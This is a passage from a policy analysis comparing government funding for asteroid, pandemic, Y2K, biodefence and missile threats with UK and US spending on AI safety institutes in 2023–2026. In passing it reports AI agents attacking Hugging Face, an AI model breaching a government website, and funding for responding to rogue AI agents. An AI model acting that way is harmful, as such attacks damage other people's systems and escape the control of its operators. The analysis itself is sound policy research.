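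DART also tests the idea that governments hold back because they doubt that money would help. In September 2022 the spacecraft hit its target and moved it, which was unusually clear evidence that prevention can work. Yet NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* notes that NASA has no further mission planned to find or deflect asteroids after the NEO Surveyor telescope. That is why the projected budget drops so steeply in 2028. Of the remaining $81 million, $44 million is for work other than the telescope, which is not much more than the whole programme received in 2014, before adjusting for inflation.

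Funding for spacecraft under construction is hard to cut. In 2025 the White House proposed to take 47% off NASA's science budget, yet its request for planetary defence was a little above the 2024 level. A year later it again sought deep cuts to research but kept the NEO Surveyor telescope, and congressional appropriators allotted the telescope $283.7 million for fiscal 2027, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). The telescope's funding was less secure earlier, when less of its hardware had been built. In 2023 it needed $174.2 million and got $90 million. Its estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and its launch slipped by two years.

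### Pandemics

The alarm over COVID-19 was not enough to produce a budget for prevention. The White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) reported that the disease had killed more than 623,000 Americans by mid-August 2021 and put the economic damage at $16 trillion. A pandemic on that scale every 20 years would cost an average of $800 billion a year. The plan called for $65.3 billion over seven to ten years (Buntz, 2021), which works out to about 1% of that average loss each year. For comparison with threats that come from an enemy, the plan noted that the country spent $20 billion a year on missile defence and $170 billion a year on preventing terrorism.

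| Date | White House request | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | $15 billion as a first instalment, down from $30 billion | House bill began with $15.8 billion, fell to $3 billion, then died in the Senate |
| Early 2022 | $22.5 billion for continuing the COVID response | Negotiators cut it to $15.6 billion, then dropped it |
| March 2022 | $88.2 billion over five years for future biological threats | Did not pass it |
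| March 2023 | $20 billion over five years | Did not pass it |

The 2021 figures come from The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* and KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions*. The COVID response figures come from The Nation's *Congress Drags Its Feet on Funding Covid Care*. The two later requests come from the White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022) and the Congressional Research Service (2022). The Hill's figure of $10 billion for preparedness in the scaled-down House package probably includes some general public health money that KFF, a health policy research group, lists separately.

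KFF's breakdown of the House bill shows what happened when Democrats had to halve the cost of the whole package. They cut money for pandemic preparedness by 81% and money for public health infrastructure, in the same part of the bill, by 55%, from $36 billion to $16.2 billion. The remaining infrastructure money would have gone to state health departments, community health centres, children's hospitals, nursing schools and medical training programmes. These recipients already exist in every state and can tell their representatives what they would lose from a cut. The American Prospect similarly said that pandemic prevention had no ready-made constituency. That is slightly too strong, since 25 organizations signed a letter asking for $16 billion (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *25 Stakeholder Groups ask Congress to Support the $16 Billion Funding Level*, 2021). But they were asking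 for a new programme, and no organization yet relied on it to pay staff.

Congress spent enormous sums on the emergency, and some of that money paid for lasting capacity such as genetic sequencing of viruses. But it wouldn't pay separately to prepare for the next pandemic. Healy and Malhotra found the same preference for response over preparation among American voters.

Ordinary budgets also changed little. For fiscal 2023 the White House asked Congress to raise the core budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) by 357%, with almost all of the increase going through the new preparedness fund. Congressional Research Service figures imply that the CDC's budget rose by only 9%, from about $8.5 billion to about $9.3 billion, assuming that the totals for the two years cover the same programmes. This fits Wildavsky's account of budgets changing in small steps, since the increase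 was only slightly larger than usual even after the worst pandemic in a century.

Alarm about COVID did fade, and Bloomberg Government's *Federal Covid Response Shrinks as New Funding Stalls in Congress* links the administration's difficulties to falling cases and deaths. But fading attention doesn't fully explain the lack of funding. The Nation describes a dispute that divided Democrats over whether to pay for the 2022 request with relief money that states hadn't spent. And for some politicians the pandemic stayed important and became a reason to spend less. In 2023, as the main preparedness law was about to lapse, 19 Republicans in Congress wanted to return its funding to pre-COVID levels and complained of "tyrannical, incompetent and largely unchecked public health bureaucrats", according to Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2024). The law lapsed that September, and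 Congress had still not renewed it by the following January. In August 2025 the health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the technology that had made fast COVID vaccines possible.

An event can make millions of people care about a subject while dividing them over the agency in charge of it. This matters for AI because people who expect a serious incident to increase funding tend to assume that it would also produce agreement about who should get the money.

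### The year 2000 repair

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900 and might miscalculate pensions, interest or maintenance dates, or stop working. Although there was no enemy and nobody had been hurt, the US government spent about $8.5 billion on repairs over five years, nearly four times the $2.3 billion that the Office of Management and Budget had expected in early 1997. In October 1998 Congress added an emergency fund of $3.35 billion.

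The Y2K problem was easier to prevent than most threats. The deadline was public and could not be moved, so no official gained by waiting a year for better information. Programmers also knew how to find the date code, correct it, and set the clock forward to test whether the system still worked. Agencies could count how many of their critical systems they had fixed, and a House subcommittee graded their progress, giving many failing marks.

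No permanent agency ran the Y2K repair effort. President Clinton appointed a coordinator, John Koskinen, with a small temporary council, and each department repaired its own computers. This is evidence against the view that a threat needs its own agency before it gets funding. The government probably funded the work because it was protecting itself. A department that ignored the problem risked failing to pay its own beneficiaries, so every department had its own reason to ask for money. Companies were in the same position and paid for their own repairs. The Commerce Department estimated total American spending at around $100 billion. The argument that companies should pay works well when a failure would mainly hurt the company that caused it, but much of the harm from AI would fall on others.

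Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the money spent fixing the Year 2000 computer bug was well spent. Sceptics point to countries such as Italy, which prepared late and had few failures. Defenders answer that such countries relied less on old custom-built systems and benefited from software that others had already corrected. The argument hardly affected budgets, because the spending ended with the deadline. The episode shows that a government can pay for prevention on time even when there is no enemy, but it is little guide to sustaining a programme against a danger that has no date.

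### Anthrax and Project BioShield

In the weeks after 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Civilian spending on biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in fiscal 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002. In January 2003 President Bush proposed Project BioShield, a government programme to buy vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attack. That October Congress set aside $5.6 billion to fund it for the next ten years.

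The advance mattered because companies could expect to sell an anthrax vaccine only to governments, and a firm that spent years developing one needed to believe the government would still have money to buy it. The first large contract, worth $877.5 million, went to a small company called VaxGen. The government cancelled the contract in 2006 after VaxGen missed its deadlines. That year Congress also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority to manage such projects.

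In this case, money came before the specialist agency and a capable industry, and helped to create both. By the time the ten-year fund ran out, several firms depended on federal purchases. Congress gave BioShield $255 million in fiscal 2014, less than the fund's yearly average, but this had risen to $825 million by 2024. Officials still consider the wider effort underfunded. The *2022-2026 PHEMCE Budget*, from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, estimated that developing and stockpiling medical defences would take $64 billion over five years.

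Biodefence and pandemic preparedness are the closest comparison among the five cases, because the same health department handles both with much the same tools, including vaccines, drugs and stockpiles. Congress guaranteed a decade of biodefence funding after an attack that killed five people, but it wouldn't pass the first instalment of pandemic preparedness funding after a disease had killed more than 600,000 Americans. The obvious difference is that biodefence protects against an enemy.

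BioShield and the pandemic plan differed in ways other than the presence of an enemy. The anthrax letters followed the worst terrorist attack in American history, and in 2003 officials were also warning of Iraqi biological weapons. The pandemic plan cost about ten times as much as BioShield, came after trillions of dollars of relief, and depended on a bill with no Republican support. An earlier episode counts against the enemy explanation too. In November 2005, amid worry about bird flu, Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic, and Congress provided $6.1 billion of it within about eight months, although there was no enemy and no pandemic had begun. The request was moderate in size, Bush's party controlled Congress, and Hurricane Katrina had recently embarrassed the government.

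The sender was probably not a foreign terrorist. The FBI concluded that an American scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent the letters, though a later review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle it. By then the programme was well established. The enemy officials had in mind in 2001 drove the spending, and a correction years later did not undo it.

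### Missile defence

Missile defence has the political advantages of a threat from hostile states, a dedicated Pentagon agency and large contractors such as Lockheed Martin, RTX and Boeing, but there is still no agreement that it works. The interceptors meant to protect the United States from intercontinental missiles have succeeded in only a little more than half of their tests, which planners script in advance. In 2022 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that no American system had yet proved effective against a realistic intercontinental missile attack. Defences against shorter-range missiles have a better record, including in combat in Ukraine and Israel, and supporters argue that even an imperfect defence may deter a small attacker.

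The Trump administration wants $17.5 billion in fiscal 2027 for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield for the whole country. It sought $17.12 billion of that through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority of the Senate pass spending outside the yearly appropriations, and only $400 million through the regular request, MeriTalk reports. The Senate Appropriations Committee instead put $9.4 billion into its regular defence bill to make the funding "stable, sustainable, and predictable". House appropriators also objected to the reconciliation plan, calling it "risky and uncoordinated". Appropriators in both chambers objected to how the money would arrive, not to whether the shield would work. The same White House budget asked for a 23% cut to NASA (Via Satellite, 2026).

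Supporters of pandemic preparedness had also sought money outside regular appropriations, in the 2021 reconciliation bill and then in the proposed five-year fund. When those failed, the CDC got a 9% rise through the regular process. Golden Dome's reconciliation money is uncertain too, but the committee responsible for regular spending moved more than half of the total into its own bill before anyone knew whether reconciliation would fail. That bill isn't law, and the final figure may be lower. Even so, the difference suggests that an established constituency helps, especially when the favoured plan runs into trouble, because someone inside the regular process is ready to fund the programme.

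Defence also had strong political support during the pandemic. Common Dreams' *Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) reports that in the summer of 2021 Democrats were considering cutting new preparedness money from $30 billion to $5 billion, days after the Senate Armed Services Committee had agreed to add $25 billion to a $715 billion Pentagon request. The two sums came from separate bills, so neither paid for the other, but the contrast suggests that more political effort went into defence than into preparedness.

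### The cases side by side

The codes below are judgements about the period when governments made their main funding decisions, and some are debatable. AI safety is in the last row.

| Case | Enemy | Agency home | Constituency | Tractability | Salience | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary defence | No | Weak | Moderate: space laboratories and contractors | High | Low, with brief peaks | $3.7 million (2009); $296.7 million (2024) |
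| Pandemic preparedness after 2020 | No | Yes | Weak: health groups | Fairly high | Very high, then falling and divided | $88.2 billion over five years requested, fund never passed |
| Year 2000 repair | No | Temporary council only | Strong: every department and firm with old software | High | High until the deadline | About $8.5 billion over five years, then nothing |
| Biodefence after 2001 | Yes | Yes, specialist agency from 2006 | Weak at first, then grew with the money | Moderate | High | $5.6 billion over ten years; $825 million (2024) |
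| Missile defence | Yes | Strong | Strong | Disputed | Usually low | About $20 billion a year (2021); $9.4 billion for Golden Dome alone in the Senate bill for 2027 |
| AI safety | Partly | Weak | Weak | Disputed | Unsettled | Up to $10 million a year |

A programme doesn't need an enemy to get substantial money, since the year 2000 repair, planetary defence and preparation for bird flu all got it without one. An enemy may still help a programme to last. Missile defence and BioShield continued after the fears that prompted them faded, while the year 2000 money stopped on schedule and planetary defence faces a steep fall in funding once its telescope launches. These cases can't show whether an enemy alone would be enough to secure funding, because both programmes that had one also had contractors or soon acquired them.

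Congress has funded missile defence without proof that it works, while DART showed that its method worked and that still wasn't enough to secure another mission. Doubt about whether AI safety work can succeed therefore can't by itself explain a budget as low as CAISI's. Officials who cite that doubt may be sincere, but Congress has funded far larger programmes through far longer disputes about effectiveness. Doubt probably hurts a programme more when nobody is defending it.

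Greater attention to a threat has a poor record of producing lasting spending on preparedness. The Chelyabinsk meteor had no measurable effect on spending, and COVID-19 led to relief spending but little preparation. The anthrax letters did lead to a lasting budget, because Congress responded with a ten-year commitment. Speed doesn't explain the difference, since BioShield's money came two years after the letters and the pandemic plan came about eighteen months after the first lockdowns. The asteroid budget grew more than fortyfold in ten years despite low attention to the threat.

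That growth also counts against the most pessimistic version of the claim that AI budgets are low because the problem is new. A small programme can grow by more than a few per cent a year. At the asteroid programme's pace, about 45% a year from 2009 to 2019, CAISI would reach AISI's present budget in roughly six years instead of almost fifty. But the asteroid budget grew in jumps, when the search became useful for another project, and the passage of time alone did not raise it between 2005 and 2009.

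Spending on these threats tracks the presence of a constituency, a group with a stake in the spending, more closely than any other feature. But spending also creates constituencies, as BioShield did, so a programme that has had a large budget for years will always appear to have one. The House bill of 2021 is better evidence, because the clinics and hospitals in that case existed before the vote and lost less money than preparedness did. The repair of computers for the year 2000 suggests that the constituency need not be contractors, and that government departments that fear for their own operations can also fill that role.

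Five hand-picked cases can show that a feature isn't always necessary, but they can't measure how much each feature contributes. Some features also occur together. For example, the only threat with a fixed deadline also had the best-understood repair. All five threats are famous enough to have had programmes, so the comparison leaves out dangers that governments ignored altogether, which might show what happens to a problem with no political support. Dollar totals are also misleading, because interceptors and space telescopes cost far more than a team testing software. No case involves a technology that American companies were racing to build, so the comparison can't test race framing. Missile defence shows that a threat from a rival state can attract money, and the agency that enforces export controls against China has a much larger budget than CAISI, but both efforts work against the rival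 and neither restrains an American industry.

CAISI most closely resembles the asteroid search before 2010, which had a few million dollars, one responsible official, broad scientific agreement that the work was worth doing, and no industry that needed it. Supporters of the asteroid search knew how often asteroids hit the Earth. Advocates for AI safety funding have no comparable figure for AI disasters, and some of the companies whose products they want to test would rather the government left them alone.

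## Comparing countries

Some countries have a large AI industry to protect and others have almost none, so comparing them can test whether fear of falling behind keeps safety budgets low, which the five American threats couldn't. The United States and the United Kingdom make the most useful pair. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, but CAISI's budget is only about a ninth of AISI's, so Britain spends about seventy times as much relative to the size of its economy.

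### How Britain's institute got its money

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a £100 million taskforce on the most powerful AI models. The government modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID vaccines, in which an outsider ran a small team with direct access to the top of government. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, ran the AI taskforce and reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. That November, Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, inside the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

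The think tank Chatham House describes the £100 million as a commitment over two years, or £50 million a year. The government also said it would keep the institute's funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the need continued. In Wildavsky's terms, AISI therefore started with a base several times larger than CAISI's and a promise to maintain it.

Labour won the 2024 election and kept the institute. Its 2025 spending review gave AISI £240 million. According to Highways Magazine, this comes from an allocation that runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30. That averages £60 million a year, but the institute reports £66 million, so either the money is not spread evenly or some of it comes from elsewhere. Either way, its yearly budget grew by a fifth to a third in about three years, under both main parties. DSIT (2026) reported that by then the institute had more than 100 technical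 staff, had tested over 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers.

All of this happened before the incidents of 2026, so those incidents can't explain why Britain was already spending so much more. AI was in the news in both Britain and the United States in 2023, but Britain had a prime minister who took up the subject himself, much like the "entrepreneur" in Wilson's theory of regulation. He also needed to persuade fewer people than an American president would. A British government with a majority can put a sum in its budget and expect Parliament to approve it, whereas Congress writes its own spending bills every year. That difference, which isn't specific to AI, could account for a good part of the gap in spending.

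### The October 2026 Budget

Chancellor John Healey announced most of his AI package on 24 October 2026, and the Budget followed on 28 October. The table shows the security items. HM Treasury's 24 October release does not list the agentic unit among them, so the unit's entry comes from Professional Security (2026), which quotes the Budget.

| Item | Sum | What it pays for | Period in the 24 October release |
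|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Testing, research and technical standards | None given |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents | Item not listed |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | £100 million for a laboratory, £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures | None given |
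| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents that defend British networks, including a £25 million fund for British firms | None given (the Budget calls it a first phase) |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | AI tools that look for weak points in infrastructure | None given |

The missing time periods matter most for AISI. The Treasury did give a period for another item in the same release, £23 million "over the next three years" for an institute that studies AI's economic effects. If AISI's £120 million also covers three years, it adds £40 million a year and raises the annual budget to about £106 million, roughly fourteen times CAISI's appropriation. If it covers four years, the annual budget would be £96 million. If it covers only one year, the budget would reach £186 million, about twenty-five times CAISI's appropriation, and then fall back.

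Most of the money seems to be new. The Treasury calls AISI's sum "additional". techUK, which had asked for more AISI funding, says the Budget has new money for AI security and cyber defence but repackages existing money for quantum technology. However, the Cyber Shield was not a new programme. The National Cyber Security Centre had already announced it in May, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026).

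The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in private support from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly not in cash. According to Arab 48's *بريطانيا تنشئ مختبرًا للأمن البيولوجي بدعم من "أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك* (2026), each company will provide up to £100 million in the form of credits for using its models, along with computing from OpenAI and technical support from Anthropic. The companies set the price of those credits, so the support probably costs them much less than the stated amount. The laboratory will be an independent non-profit outside any ministry.

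The five items total £455 million. A little over a third of that, £160 million for AISI and the agentic unit, is for AI safety in the strict sense. The rest goes to cyber defence and biological threats. Some of it would also help against a natural outbreak, but the Treasury introduced the package as a way to keep the country "safe from hostile threats". This fits the enemy explanation, particularly Mueller's point that an enemy affects what a government buys. Even so, Britain put the £160 million into work that does not depend on an enemy, in a tight year. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) says the country will pay an average of £14 billion a year more in debt interest than forecasters expected in the spring.

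### Seven governments

Few other governments publish figures comparable to the British and American ones. Canada published one in its 2024 federal budget. Japan and South Korea placed their AI safety institutes inside larger public bodies, and China's counterpart is a network of existing institutions, so it is hard to establish a separate budget for any of the three.

| Government | Leading AI companies | Home of the institute | Powers | Money |
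|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Tests models by agreement with companies | $10 million a year |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, which the American company Alphabet owns | Cabinet Office since July 2026, DSIT before that | Tests models by agreement with companies | £66 million a year, plus £120 million |
| European Union | Mistral, some way behind the leaders | AI Office, in the European Commission | Can demand information, test models and fine companies | €100 million to €1 billion for the whole AI Act |
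| Canada | Cohere, some way behind the leaders | Industry ministry | Research and advice | C$50 million over five years |
| Japan | None among the leaders | A technology agency under the economy ministry | Guidance and testing methods | No separate figure confirmed |
| South Korea | Naver and LG, some way behind the leaders | A state research institute under the science ministry | Research and testing; the ministry enforces a separate AI law | No separate figure confirmed |
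| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | A network of existing institutions | None of its own; regulators assess public AI services before launch | No separate figure confirmed |

Chatham House's European total is ten times the one on the EA Crux Project's wiki. Both cover the whole Act, so neither gives much information about catastrophic risk.

The column on powers shows why budgets alone can mislead. Under the AI Act, companies that sell the most capable models in Europe must test them at their own expense and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them if they don't. This puts the "companies should pay" explanation into law and lets a small public budget achieve more. China also makes companies bear much of the cost, although its assessments concentrate heavily on political content. Britain has no comparable law. Chatham House notes that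 the Labour government had promised to regulate AI but concentrated on attracting American investment instead. Britain therefore looks more active relative to the EU when compared by budget than by rules. But enforcing rules takes public money too, and Chatham House finds that regulators generally lack the computing power and technical staff to check what companies tell them.

### Do countries with more to lose spend less?

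If governments underfund safety because they fear losing a race, the countries nearest the front should spend the least. The United States fits this pattern, and so does Canada, though only relative to the size of its economy. Canada's C$50 million over five years comes to about US$7 million a year, slightly less than the US CAISI gets, but its economy is less than a tenth the size of America's. As a share of GDP, Canada spends roughly ten times as much as the United States, and Britain seventy times as much.

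Whether to compare total spending or spending as a share of the economy depends on the question. Testing a model costs about the same in Ottawa as in Washington, so the total shows what an institute can do. The share better shows a government's willingness to pay, which is what the race explanation is about. But three countries are weak evidence of a pattern, and Britain and Canada differ sevenfold although neither has a national champion among the leading AI companies.

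Some of the best evidence comes from within Europe, where, according to Chatham House, France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, citing competitiveness. Both countries had young companies that hoped to build such models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. However, this dispute was about rules rather than spending, and binding rules restrict companies much more directly than a public testing centre does.

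China fits the race explanation poorly. It is the closest rival to the United States, with AI investment that Chatham House expected to reach $98 billion in 2025, compared with $110 billion of reported private investment in America. Yet Chinese regulators delay the release of public AI services until they pass an assessment. A government in a race can evidently still slow its own companies when it cares enough about what their products might do.

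American behaviour in September 2026 is even harder to explain as fear of slowing companies down. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to Politico reporting cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Officials who thought that testing only slowed companies down would not insist on testing first. The race may explain why Washington resists binding rules, but it explains the $10 million less well, because the administration wants the tests that the money would pay for.

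Britain is also in the race. The same Budget gave £140 million to the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. That is £20 million more than AISI's increase.

### An institute close to the prime minister

Six of the seven governments have a named institute or office for AI safety, and China has a network, so having one can't explain why Britain spends so much more. Britain's AISI differs from the others in its closeness to the people who decide budgets. Hogarth reported to the prime minister from the start, while CAISI is deep inside the Commerce Department.

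AISI managed this without a parent department devoted to its subject. DSIT's accounts for the year to March 2026 list the institute under a goal called "technology you can trust", which emphasises children's safety online. The goal's only indicator is the share of adults who say they have come across harmful content. None of the ten principal risks on the department's register at the end of the year concerned harm from advanced AI. The omission is not very surprising, because the register covers threats to the department's own work, but it does suggest that the institute's funding depended more on support from the top than on its department's priorities.

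In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT on his first day. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that he also let the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend cabinet, the highest rank AI has had in British government. Responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister. Hogarth, still the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize at random, and Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake".

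The move is a partial test of the race explanation, which predicts that funding will fall if the institute's new department exists to promote the industry. The Cabinet Office has a mixed role. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, its new AI Taskforce is to pursue growth, prosperity and public sector transformation, and the office also leads on AI adoption across the civil service. Three months after the move, the institute received its extra £120 million. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the summer's incidents came between the move and the increase.

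The agentic unit more clearly supports the idea that alarm leads to a budget request only when there is an organization to make one. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital ministry would work out how to contain incidents with AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Sixteen days later the Budget included £40 million for a unit to do that. Officials must have prepared the sum before the speech, which they could do because Britain already had people whose job was to study such agents.

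It is still hard to say whether the institute's position in government led to its funding. Sunak cared about the subject and gave AISI both its access to the top of government and its first £100 million. But he left office in 2024, and two prime ministers from the other party have since raised the budget. That access and an established base probably helped the funding continue.

### Leaving the cost to others

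Rough figures show how far the British and American budgets are from what Olson's theory predicts. Suppose each country's share of the potential losses from AI matches its share of the world economy, about 3% for Britain and 26% for the United States. Britain then recovers the $88 million it spends on AISI only if the institute's work is worth more than about $2.7 billion to the world. For the United States, the same programme would need to be worth only about $340 million. Any testing that benefits Britain by more than it costs should benefit the United States by several times its cost, yet Britain pays for it.

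The White House's actions in September are evidence against one possible explanation, that the United States relies on Britain for testing. Britain's institute does test American models, and it gives its testing software, Inspect, away to anyone. But a government content to let Britain pay for testing would want British testers to see the models, and the White House opposed their access, citing security concerns that may well have been sincere.

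Cost-sharing is a more plausible explanation for Canada, Japan and South Korea, which belong to an international network with AISI and can use its methods. Their cautious spending could equally come from modest ambitions, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

### Whether Britain is buying influence

One reply is that British spending is also competitive. On this view, Britain can't win a contest to build the best models, so it competes to be the place where others have them tested. Bloomberg's report in NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, presents the institute as central to Britain's attempt to keep a foothold in AI and to play a different political role from Brussels. Burnham told the United Nations that Britain should be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, and he plans to make that the main focus of its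 G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Treasury made the commercial case openly in its release, saying that the security money gives investors "confidence to build here".

Much of the reply is true, and it identifies benefits to Britain alone that would make its spending consistent with Olson's theory. It also changes what we should expect fear of falling behind to do. That fear may lead officials in a leading country to see safety work as a burden on their own top companies, but it can be a reason to fund safety work in a country that can't lead. Other governments may not be able to copy Britain's strategy, however, because a second honest broker would be worth much less than the first.

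The influence also depends on American consent. AISI sees models before release only through voluntary agreements (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). In early September, Anthropic left the institute out of testing for the first time, for its Mythos 5.1 model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organization outside the United States had access to the model. The White House request came later that month. Narayan announced on 12 October that access had been restored, but when reporters asked whether it would last, he said that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

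If the government had wanted only influence, the September episode should have made the institute look like a poor investment, yet the government raised the institute's budget within weeks. One could argue that Britain was paying more to make itself harder to exclude, and ministers used the episode to argue for more British technology. But the £40 million for responding to rogue agents is hard to explain as a bid for influence, since it mainly protects people in Britain.

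### One set of incidents, different responses

The incidents of 2026 crossed borders, so all these governments faced them at about the same time. In Britain the PHP flaws took 32 government services offline, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. So something that differed between the countries must explain why Britain responded with money.

Britain planned to legislate as well as spend. Narayan promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to cover loss of control over AI systems and the reporting of serious incidents. The first prominent response in Washington was the voluntary pact under which companies would police themselves.

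Britain and the United States differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered. Britain has no large AI company of its own to protect, its institute is close to the prime minister, its government can pass its own budget, and it wants to be the world's referee. Any one of these could produce the same result. Only three of the seven countries have usable budget figures, and one of those figures is a promise from 2024.

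Timing also limits the evidence. The Treasury published its package three days after the PHP Foundation released its fix, too soon for the package to have been designed in response. The July and September incidents had more time to affect the decision, and an AFP report in The Straits Times linked the new money to them. But AISI's budget had been rising since 2023, and techUK was already asking for more by September. The incidents may have made the increase larger, but we can't tell by how much from one Budget.

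Chatham House argues that governments may build lasting cooperation on AI only after a crisis, when inaction is worse for them than agreement. The incidents of 2026 have not yet had that effect. In the same week, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had breached a government website, Burnham proposed his global standards in New York, and Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

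## The US budget record, 2023 to 2026

US funding for CAISI goes through several stages before the centre can spend it, and officials publish figures at most of them. Some of the figures for fiscal 2027 came before the incidents of summer 2026 and some came after, so they allow a rough before-and-after test within one country. This avoids the many differences that complicated the comparison with Britain.

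### How $10 million became the usual figure

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023 and put it in NIST, which had published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks that January. The administration acted without a new law from Congress, so no statute sets out the centre's duties or guarantees its existence. NIST had measurement scientists and long experience of working with companies. But it can't compel companies to act, and its official mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness.

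Two kinds of law normally support a federal programme. An authorization permits the programme, describes its duties and suggests how much money it should get. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one year. Congress can fund a programme it has never authorized, as it has with CAISI, or order work without funding it, as it did with the asteroid search.

Each year the president sends Congress a budget request some months before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. The House and Senate appropriations committees each divide a fixed total among twelve bills. CAISI's money is in the bill for Commerce, Justice and science, so the centre competes with the FBI, federal prisons, NASA and the weather service for the same money. The two chambers must then agree on one text for the president to sign.

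Sums as small as CAISI's don't normally appear in the law. Lawmakers put them in an explanatory statement, which agencies nearly always follow because the same committees will decide their next budget. In the fiscal 2026 statement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, CAISI's $10 million is a maximum inside the $55 million minimum for NIST's AI work. Because the statement sets no minimum for CAISI, NIST could have spent $6 million on the testing centre and still complied, as long as the rest of the $55 million went to other AI research.

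Congress has given CAISI $10 million in each of three fiscal years, but it chose that figure only twice, in the 2024 bill and again in January 2026. It never finished a regular bill for 2025 and kept the government on the previous year's levels, so that year's $10 million was automatic. By January 2026, money was available. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by NIST's budget and policy directors, shows the agency's total rising from $1,157 million to $1,847 million that year. Of the $690 million increase, $663 million was for projects that individual members of Congress had requested, mostly for their own states and districts. The negotiators also rejected a White House proposal to cut NIST's research by $150 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. CAISI's funding stayed the same even though the negotiators were willing to defend NIST and spend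 heavily through it.

The centre may have to repay part of its other money, the $10 million it was awarded by the Technology Modernization Fund in July 2024. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026), citing Congress's auditors, reports that from February 2024 the fund's managers required agencies to repay at least half of any new award. Unless the fund's board made an exception, the centre must repay at least $5 million, half a year's appropriation. This would explain why some people call the award a loan and others a grant.

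It is also unclear how much of the award belongs in the 2026 total. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $4.3 million from the General Services Administration for "IT modernization" in fiscal 2025 and nothing for 2026. That money was probably part of the same award, though the centre may have spent it in a later year. Another award of that size looks unlikely soon, because both chambers' 2027 bills would give the fund only $5 million for the whole government.

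### The White House asked for more

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NIST's funding by more than half, to $854 million, and to raise CAISI's to well over twice its existing level. NIST's submission lists only one programme increase, $16.1 million and 34 new posts for AI, alongside cuts to quantum technology, biotechnology, cybersecurity, fire research and basic measurement.

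The request would bring CAISI's budget to $27 million according to the House Science Committee's charter for a July hearing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), and to $28 million according to Gates and Szakal. The totals differ because Gates and Szakal count an adjustment of just under $1 million to NIST's existing AI budget as part of CAISI's increase. Both totals include a base of about $11 million, although Congress set a maximum of $10 million, and the origin of the extra million isn't clear. Either total would be a little under a third of AISI's budget.

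The request came three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so public alarm about that attack can't have prompted it. It also doesn't fit the usual version of the race explanation, in which officials underfund safety work because it slows their own companies. NIST justified the increase by America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and part of the money would pay for a search for vulnerabilities and security threats in American and foreign models. Members of the House made a similar argument that month, asking appropriators to raise funding for NIST's AI work and CAISI to keep the country's technological edge (letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Officials and members who believe they are in a race can evidently want more testing, as long as they think it helps American products.

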